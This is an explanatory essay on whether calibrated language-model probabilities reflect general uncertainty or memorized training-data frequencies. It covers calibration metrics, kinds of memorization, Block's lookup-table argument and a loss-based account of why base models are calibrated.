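# Do Calibrated Language-Model Probabilities Reflect General Uncertainty or Memorized Associations?

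## Calibration, memorization and distribution shift: the terms

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. When people use one to answer questions, they can also obtain a probability that each answer is right. The model is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with probability p, a fraction p is correct. The calibration of actual models ranges from fairly good to very poor, depending on the material. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found that, on average, their confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

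Suppose a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* with a probability of 80%, and 80% of all the trivia answers it gives with that probability are correct. The model's confidence may depend on whatever bears on the answer, in which case it would also adjust correctly to questions unlike those in its training data. We call this *general uncertainty*. Or perhaps about 80% of the relevant passages in the training data paired the film with Fincher's name, and the model stored that proportion. A *lookup predictor* works only in this second way, taking its answer and its probability from stored cases that resemble the question. It could also be calibrated on familiar questions, so a good calibration score on trivia doesn't show which explanation is correct.

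### Where the probabilities come from

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model works and how it is trained. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, estimating how likely that token is to come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in some text, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over an enormous body of text. A model with only this training is called a *base model*.

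To generate text, a program picks one token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it might pick "David" first and then "Fincher".

Developers then usually turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model through *post-training*. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score generally measures something other than how well the model predicts text, so post-training may not preserve any calibration the base model gained from text prediction.

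Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer, or to "True" after a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" *Answer frequency* is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If 95 of 100 runs return Fincher, the confidence is about 95%. *Stated confidence* is a figure the model writes when asked how sure it is.

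For an answer one token long, the first two nearly coincide. Over many runs the answer frequency approaches the token probability, provided that the user leaves the sampling settings alone. The most important setting is the temperature T, which enters the formula that turns the model's raw scores x into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

If two candidate answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. The model then gives the first answer more often, although nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice.

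Stated confidence is a less direct measure, since the model generates the figure as text, and it often disagrees with the other two. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested both stated confidence and answer frequency in several models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy. Answer frequency over 100 repeats tracked accuracy better, and roughly matched it for the reasoning model o1-preview. Stated confidence can be much less reliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models, average stated confidence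 was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability on the same questions.

A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the confidence measure and the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed each answer from five open models and changed only the text placed before it when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, with the chance that a correct answer scored above a wrong one rising from 0.57 to 0.76. For stated confidence, that chance was 0.70. These results are a reason for caution about treating token probability as the model's real confidence and stated confidence as a bad report of it.

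### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ the number in group m. The *Brier score* skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between each probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

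Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Take ten made-up answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and the wrong one has 0.81. At 0.6, each correct answer has a squared error of 0.16, and each wrong one has 0.36. The ten squared errors add up to 2.25, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.225.

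The Brier score splits into parts that answer different questions. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula in compact form. With pₖ for the confidence in group k, aₖ for the accuracy there and a for the accuracy overall:

Brier = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is *reliability*, which is calibration error with the gaps squared, so a low value is good. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. It lowers the Brier score, so a high value is good. The last term is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which the forecaster cannot affect. The split is exact when all answers in a group share one probability, as they do here, so the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

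A forecaster who ignores the questions and puts 0.6 on all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, against 0.15 for the model, because six of the ten answers are correct. The forecaster's resolution would also be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the model's. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a classifier sees ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and has an ECE of zero because it answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence.

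Calibration can also be repaired without improving resolution. Replacing the model's 0.9 with 0.8 and its 0.6 with 0.4 lowers the ECE to zero and leaves resolution at 0.04. The correction uses no information about individual questions. Something similar seems to happen in people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. Those who had practised with an AI that gave cautious probabilities mostly learned to be less extreme. Their reliability improved from 0.063 to 0.041, with no clear gain in resolution over the other groups.

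Resolution therefore carries more of the information about individual questions, though in practice it may be low. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked models for probabilities on questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus had a reliability of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.034, against an outcome uncertainty of 0.215. Most of its Brier score of 0.193 came from how evenly the outcomes were split. Even a high resolution would not rule out a lookup predictor, because stored frequencies can also separate easy questions from hard ones.

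ECE also has technical weaknesses. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the cases in a bin get a probability of 0.35 and half get 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5 for both halves. The measured error is zero, although every probability is off by 0.15. The result also depends on the number of bins, and according to *V-ECE* (2026), the usual estimate tends to be too high. Small differences in ECE between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.

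### Three senses of memorization

The rival explanation of calibration appeals to memorization, a word that researchers use for at least three different things.

*Verbatim memorization* is the ability to reproduce a specific training text word for word. Researchers usually test for it by giving a model the start of a passage and measuring how probable the true continuation is. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando* in Meta's Llama 2 models, and in general more memorized text in larger models. A known flaw of this test is that it can count common phrases as memorized. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example "The murder was committed by John Doe", which a model may complete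 correctly without having stored the sentence, because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. They checked whether continuations were also probable after unrelated openings, and found that between 55% and 90% of the sequences earlier tests would have labeled memorized could be explained by how common they are.

*Counterfactual memorization* deals with this by asking how much the model's predictions would change if a text were missing from the training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

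mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. An unusual announcement printed in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-options notice built from a template scored 0.04, since the models that had never seen it had seen many others like it.

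*Distributional memorization* concerns frequencies in the training data rather than any particular text. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) pair phrases from questions with related phrases from answers and count them in the training data. They roughly estimate the probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase by dividing the number of times both occur in the same document by the number of times the question phrase occurs. They then compute the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's probabilities.

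The *Fight Club* answer can count as memorized in one sense but not in the others. Thousands of pages name the director, so deleting one of them would change almost nothing, and counterfactual memorization is near zero. The model may also be unable to recite any of those pages. Yet its probability could still follow the counts closely, and this distributional sense of memorization is the alternative to general uncertainty as an explanation of calibration. Wang and colleagues' measure tests it only in part, because a rank correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores their levels, but calibration depends on those levels. A model could rank answers exactly as the counts do and still be overconfident about all of them.

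Memorization is also not the opposite of generalization, although Wang and colleagues define their measures of the two as opposites. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization in language models, describes it roughly as learning that involves little generalization, but says that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that good generalization requires memorization because real data have a long tail of rare cases, many of which appear only a few times. A learner cannot tell from one example whether it is an oddity or the only example of a type that will recur. If it discards all such examples, it will fail on the rare types, which together make up a substantial share of the cases it will face. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model can combine rare items it has memorized to handle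 new cases. For instance, it might recall an obscure boiling point and use it correctly in a new calculation. Evidence that a model has stored something relevant to a question therefore does not show that its confidence is only a stored frequency.

### Kinds of distribution shift

If a lookup predictor and a model with general uncertainty can score alike on familiar questions, we need unfamiliar questions to tell them apart. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to train or calibrate a model and those used to test it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts shifts by whether the inputs change, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, or both change. Five kinds matter for calibration.

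Rewording a prompt can make a confidence threshold unreliable even when the correct answer stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold meant to limit the risk of error to 10%. The risk was 7.8% with a more formal prompt but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. A few hundred labelled examples in the new format were enough to correct the threshold.

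A *counterfactual variant* of a familiar task, such as addition in base 9, changes the rules that relate questions to answers. The usual answer is wrong, but the same method still works. Stored answers are therefore misleading, and the model's confidence should fall if it cannot apply the method.

Distribution shift can be a change in date, where the test questions are about events after the *training cutoff*, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. These questions also offer some protection against *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. The shift can also be a change in subject. For example, *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give better confidence estimates, trained them on mathematics and then tested them on science and trivia questions.

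The other shifts often come with greater difficulty, so a drop in calibration on new material may only reflect that the material is harder. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Difficulty can also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On very hard biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones barely more often than chance.

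### Credence

A *credence* is a degree of belief, usually expressed as a probability. Some philosophers think credences are real mental states that combine with desires to explain behaviour, while others think they are a summary of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean credences in the first sense.

Calibration has been attractive as evidence that a model has an internal degree of confidence, because we would expect a believer who responds well to evidence to be calibrated. If a model's probabilities match its accuracy across many subjects, something must explain the match, and an internal degree of confidence is an obvious candidate. Wei and colleagues reasoned this way when they took the positive correlation between stated confidence and accuracy as a sign that models have some notion of confidence.

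The inference has gaps. Keeling and Street cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. They add that token probabilities attach to strings of text, while a belief is about a proposition. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, but each has its own probability, and rewording the question changes all of them. One can add up the probabilities of the affirmative tokens, but it is not obvious what to do with "probably". They conclude that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

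Beliefs should also be consistent with one another, which calibration does not require. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim should have a credence of 0.3 in its denial, but a calibration score does not compare the two. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested models on claims whose truth is unsettled, using several standard methods of extracting probabilities, and found that the probabilities violated basic rules of probability.

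## Why a lookup table can be calibrated, and what could tell it apart

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply. He used it to argue against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The Turing test measures roughly that capacity by having a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to work out which is which.

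Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's replies make sense. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

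This machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. Block compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are excellent, but they aren't evidence of the player's ability. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

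A lookup table can also store confidence. Block imagined programmers writing the replies that an Aunt Bertha would give. Suppose they store her answer to every short factual question, check a sample of the answers in each subject, and store the share that were right next to every answer in that subject. If Bertha gets 80% of film questions and 60% of geography questions right, the machine answers "Who directed *Fight Club*?" with "David Fincher, 0.8". It is calibrated because its confidence in each subject matches the share of its answers that are right. It also has some resolution, since it gives higher confidence to its film answers, which are right more often. But it has no information about whether the Fincher answer is more likely to be right than any other film answer.

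A single answer is either right or wrong, so a table of individually checked answers would not need a figure like 0.8. The figure makes sense only because it covers a group of questions, and it stays accurate only as long as people ask questions like the ones the programmers checked.

### The size of the table

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimated that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones (a number Block called arbitrary), which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott (2013) counted more carefully in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even if judges must use mostly the 10,000 most common words and keep each message under 500 characters, they can write about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different messages, and the table needs a branch for each one at every turn. The observable universe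 contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, which are units of space far smaller than any particle.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation. If the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, and had to be small enough for signals to cross it during the conversation, the limit would be about 27 seconds. More space would hardly help, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. In a simpler calculation that ignores signalling time, making the universe ten times older (and so larger) raises the limit only from 36.6 to 37.2 seconds. Shieber concludes that a test this short is not a Turing test, so the memorizing machine is no objection to the Turing test.

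Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that an intelligent system must avoid this kind of exponential explosion. Block replied that making this amendment means conceding the point, because it puts a condition on the inner process.

Logical possibility is of little use to someone who wants to know how an actual language model works, but the size objection is also weaker against a table of single answers. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, as Block estimates, and each entry takes 100 bytes, the table would take up 100 petabytes, which a large data centre can store. Filling it would be harder, because the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 was trained on only 2 trillion tokens (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction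 to Language Models*), enough for at most 10¹¹ twenty-word sentences, or one in ten thousand of those the table needs.

A literal lookup table cannot answer a question it doesn't contain. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. Language models, however, do respond sensibly to new inputs. The paper cites a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello that almost always made legal moves, even in parts of the game missing from its training data. We can therefore rule out the literal table as an account of language models.

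### Lookup predictors that could exist

A *nearest-match predictor* can handle a question it hasn't stored by using the most similar ones it has. Yetman illustrates this with a toy English–French translator that sorts words by their pairs of letters. It has stored "chat" for "cat" and "chaton" for "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it finds that "kitten" shares the most pairs ("ki", "it" and "tt") and returns "chaton". A confidence predictor could work the same way, by finding the hundred stored questions most similar to a new one and returning the share it had answered correctly.

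A *phrase-frequency predictor* stores counts of words. Millière and Buckner describe early language models of this kind, n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word sequence from how often its parts occur together. If "Fincher" follows "*Fight Club* was directed by David" in 80 of 100 cases, the predictor assigns it a probability of 0.8. This is the share of passages that contain the name, which may differ from the share of answers assigned 0.8 that are right. For example, if 80% of pages named Fincher and the rest were scattered over a dozen other directors, a careful reader would be much more than 80% sure that Fincher was the director. The predictor is calibrated on questions only if the two shares happen to agree.

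Both predictors are easy to build, and both can be calibrated on familiar questions. Millière and Buckner suggest adopting the null hypothesis that language models are like Block's machine, and keeping it until evidence refutes it. That hypothesis is worth testing in the form of these two predictors.

The boundary between lookup and general uncertainty is less sharp for these predictors than for the literal table. Block thought that a fairly small set of stored conversations plus a "bag of tricks" might do as well in a Turing test as most people. McDermott objects that such tricks could equally be called programming techniques, and that a program with enough of them to pass would no longer be trivial. Yetman argues that a nearest-match system needs some representation of inputs' features to compare a new input with stored ones, so this kind of retrieval is itself a way of using representations.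 *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds that whether memorization is compatible with representation depends on how much we require of a representation.

Whether a model has general uncertainty depends on which features its confidence is based on, so evidence that it has internal representations would not show that it has general uncertainty. A predictor that matches questions by their spelling will go wrong when a small change in wording changes the answer. But if it matched them by everything that affects the chance of a correct answer, it would have general uncertainty, however it stored its data.

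### Whether the inner process matters

Some philosophers would deny that a system's inner process determines whether it has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like a human being. On a *dispositionalist* view, Rudolfo has beliefs whatever is inside his head, because believing something is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. *Interpretationists* such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. *Representationalists* disagree with both and require an internal representation that plays the right role.

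McDermott defends the table without assuming any of these views. Suppose we grant mental states to a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert the program into a table by working out all its responses in advance, much as programmers precompute results to speed up software. The table would then be an optimized version of the same program, and it is unclear why optimization should remove the mental states. *Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a different reply to Block, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

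If one of these replies succeeds, a table that gave the right confidence for every possible question might have credences. But the replies don't help a predictor that gives the right confidence only for familiar questions, because dispositions include what a system would do in situations that never arise. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film is disposed to become less sure on learning that the source was unreliable, and to be surprised if the claim turns out to be false. A predictor that returns 0.8 regardless lacks these dispositions. Altered questions therefore give a representationalist indirect evidence about the process, and they test part of what a dispositionalist takes a credence to be.

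Keeling and Street warn that even if language models have credences, the methods researchers use to measure them may not track the truth. This worry applies to calibration scores on familiar questions, because Aunt Bertha's table would score well.

### A first example: altered questions

A lookup predictor and a predictor with general uncertainty could both give every answer a confidence of 0.8 on ordinary additions, and both be right 80% of the time. The next test could use additions in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8.

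The lookup predictor returns the same answers as before, with the same stored confidence. Some are still correct: 23 + 14 is 37 in both base 10 and base 9, because no column adds up to 9 or more. If the base-10 answer is also correct in base 9 for five-eighths of the questions, the predictor is right on 0.8 × 5/8 = 50% of them. The other predictor works out the sums in base 9. It makes more mistakes than usual and lowers its confidence to 0.55, and 55% of its answers are right.

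| Predictor | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Lookup | Altered | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| General uncertainty | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| General uncertainty | Altered | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

No calibration test on the familiar questions could have distinguished the lookup predictor from the other predictor. Accuracy on the altered questions would barely have distinguished them, since it differs by only five percentage points. Their Brier scores on those questions differ more, at 0.34 for the lookup predictor and about 0.25 for the other.

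Real models can also perform alike on familiar questions and differ on new ones. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four tiny models on single-digit sums but withheld those that combine 5 and 7. All four learned the sums they had seen. On the withheld sums, the smallest model answered correctly in all 40 attempts, while the other three never did. But that model failed every new addition with numbers up to 19, so passing one test on unseen questions is weak evidence of a general method.

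A more sophisticated nearest-match predictor than the one in the example could have a stored rule that lowers its confidence whenever a question looks unusual, and it might arrive at 0.55 by chance. A better test would use two alterations that look equally unusual but have different effects on accuracy. For example, writing a sum in words and moving it to base 9 might look equally strange, but only the change of base affects the answer. A rule based on strangeness would lower confidence equally for both, while general uncertainty would lower it more for the alteration that reduces accuracy more.

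A related test is to reword the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, reason that a model which responds to the meaning of a question should give the same distribution of answers however it is phrased, for example when asked who was British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour or who succeeded Balfour in that office. A model that relies on memorized wording may give different distributions, even if its accuracy is the same. But giving the same distribution for every phrasing would not rule out lookup, since a nearest-match predictor could also match questions by meaning.

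### A second example: a changed mix

Calibration can also fail when nothing has been looked up. Imagine a student who does multiplications mentally and is 70% confident in every answer. The student gets 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones, but can't tell which are which. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

and the student is perfectly calibrated. On a test with 10% easy and 90% hard questions, it is

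0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

and the gap is 0.16. The student uses the same method on both tests and is exactly as good at each kind of question as before.

The general result follows from the rules of probability. Let P describe the original test and Q the new one, let c be a level of confidence, and let g stand for a group of questions, such as the easy ones. Among the answers given with confidence c on the new test, accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of those answers:

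E_Q[correct | c] = Σ_g Q(g | c) Q(correct | g, c)

The left side is an expected value, with a correct answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it equals accuracy. If only the mix of questions has changed, accuracy within each group is the same on both tests, and Q(correct | g, c) can be replaced with P(correct | g, c):

E_Q[correct | c] = Σ_g Q(g | c) P(correct | g, c)

Calibration on the original test guarantees only that this sum equals c with the old weights, P(g | c). A different test can change the weights, and the sum can then take any value between the lowest and highest group accuracy. For the student, that means accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

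A change in the mix of questions could also produce the lookup predictor's gap of 0.3. Suppose 60% of the familiar questions are of a kind the predictor always gets right, and 40% are of a harder kind it gets right half the time. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the new test contains only the harder kind, accuracy falls to 0.5 while confidence stays at 0.8. Someone who saw only these two numbers couldn't tell whether the predictor had looked anything up.

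The formula also implies that calibration survives any change in the mix of questions if accuracy equals c within every group, because the weighted average is then c whatever the weights. General uncertainty requires something close to this: calibration within each kind of question as well as on average. A detailed enough lookup table could also achieve this for every kind of question it had stored, so evidence that tells the two apart has to include kinds the table had not stored.

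Researchers can keep the mix of original question types fixed by pairing each altered question with its original. The altered questions may still be harder, and a person adding in base 9 for the first time might be overconfident despite working out every sum. Losing calibration on the altered questions therefore does not prove that a model relies on lookup.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A test is informative when the stored figure and the correct figure are likely to differ. For events after the training cutoff, the evidence is whether the model's confidence falls appropriately when its knowledge runs out. Block considered the objection that a machine recorded last year couldn't discuss this year's news. He replied that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of current events, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.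 Not knowing about recent events is therefore no evidence of lookup. Even a test of confidence on recent events can miss lookup, because a predictor that has stored how often incumbents win elections will stay calibrated for as long as they keep winning at the old rate.

The two hypotheses are also extremes, and a model may fit one or the other at different times or on different questions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that first memorized examples of modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), then learned a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorized. The predictions below therefore work best when applied to one kind of question at a time.

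| Test | If confidence comes from lookup | If it reflects general uncertainty | Why the lookup pattern might appear anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data counts | Confidence follows the counts, even among questions with equal accuracy | Confidence follows accuracy, and counts add little once accuracy is fixed | Frequent mention can be real evidence that a claim is true |
| Contamination | Calibration is good on leaked questions and worse on fresh ones | Calibration is similar on both, even if accuracy differs | The fresh questions may be harder |
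| Altered tasks | Confidence stays near its old level while accuracy falls | Confidence falls about as far as accuracy | The model may misjudge how hard the new task is |
| Known probabilities | Answers drift towards familiar figures when the numbers change | Answers follow the numbers in the question | The model may make mistakes in arithmetic |
| Training cutoff | Confidence stays at the level that suited past events, and calibration worsens if the rates change | Calibration holds, though resolution may fall | The later questions may be a different mix |
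| New domains | Confidence carries over from the most similar familiar subject | Confidence adjusts to accuracy in the new subject | The new subject may have more hard questions |

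## How next-token training produces calibration, and where its guarantee ends

### The first reports

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) was an early report that large base models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it much less closely afterwards.

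The whole answer in these tests is one token, such as A or B. Training adjusts the probability of every token directly, so calibration there is not very surprising. It also doesn't guarantee coherent text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish. Calibration on open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways, is harder to explain.

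### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. They start by sorting a model's possible outputs into classes with the same meaning. "Fincher", "It was David Fincher" and "David Fincher directed it" all belong to one class. For a question x, the probability of a meaning k is the total probability of all the texts z that express it:

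π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with meaning k

The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely meaning, which the researchers estimate by how often the model gives an answer with that meaning. The model is *calibrated by meaning* if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

### Why a miscalibrated model could lower its loss

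Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Training minimizes the model's *loss*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text that occurs. This model could lower its loss with a simple rule that reduces the probability of every text expressing the most probable meaning whenever that meaning has a probability of 0.7.

To apply the rule, multiply the probabilities of those texts by e^τ, with τ negative, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. With c for confidence and a for accuracy, the average loss on these questions changes by

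L(τ) − L(0) = −τa + log(1 − c + c·e^τ)

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small reduction in confidence lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small increase does. If they are equal, changing τ cannot lower the loss. In the example, the best value is τ ≈ −0.44, which reduces confidence to 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question.

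A model is *locally loss-optimal* for a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues consider adjustments that change the probability of the top meaning by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated by meaning on a set of questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for these adjustments on those questions. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

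The possible reduction in loss shrinks quickly as the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. A model that is right 69% of the time at 70% confidence could lower its loss by only about 0.0002 per question, a hundredth of the reduction in the example. Training therefore works much more weakly against small calibration errors than against large ones.

The next step assumes that a base model has already made every adjustment it could easily learn, because otherwise training would have found it. "Easily" means roughly that the finished model could learn the adjustment through LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. A theorem that Błasiok and colleagues published in 2024 partly supports this assumption. They showed, roughly, that once a loss has been minimized over a family of neural networks, adjustments that somewhat smaller networks can represent cannot reduce it further.

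The assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. It also fits how developers train language models, which is to watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, which Nakkiran and colleagues suggest is why some classifiers are severely overconfident.

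It remains to ask when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Fincher" answers less common it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on an answer. The correct change for each candidate token turns out to be simple:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (e^τ − 1)·g)

Here g is the chance that the finished answer will have the top meaning if this token comes next. Suppose the model can start its answer in three ways, and that after "It" it goes on to name Fincher two-thirds of the time:

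| First word | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fincher | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| It | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Spielberg | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

After the same correction to the later words, the total probability of naming Fincher falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can work out g, a slightly larger model could represent this adjustment. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find it.

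This leads to the conjecture that a base model will be calibrated by meaning wherever it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't have to be able to identify the correct answer, so a researcher can check this condition without an answer key.

The argument applies to any predictor with a low enough loss, however it arrives at its answers. Aunt Bertha's table, which assigns 0.8 to every film answer and 0.6 to every geography answer, also meets the argument's condition, because both figures match the table's accuracy and no adjustment based on them would lower its loss. So an explanation of why base models are calibrated is not yet evidence that they have general uncertainty.

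### The test on real models

The conjecture predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction for post-trained models, whose training used other objectives, or for models that reason at length before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, mostly on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples, and the model responded with a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a *chain of thought*, in which it writes out its reasoning first. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE,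 which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

Only base models giving short answers or sentences were reliably well calibrated. The errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the base models, though the post-trained figures are extreme:

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
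| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

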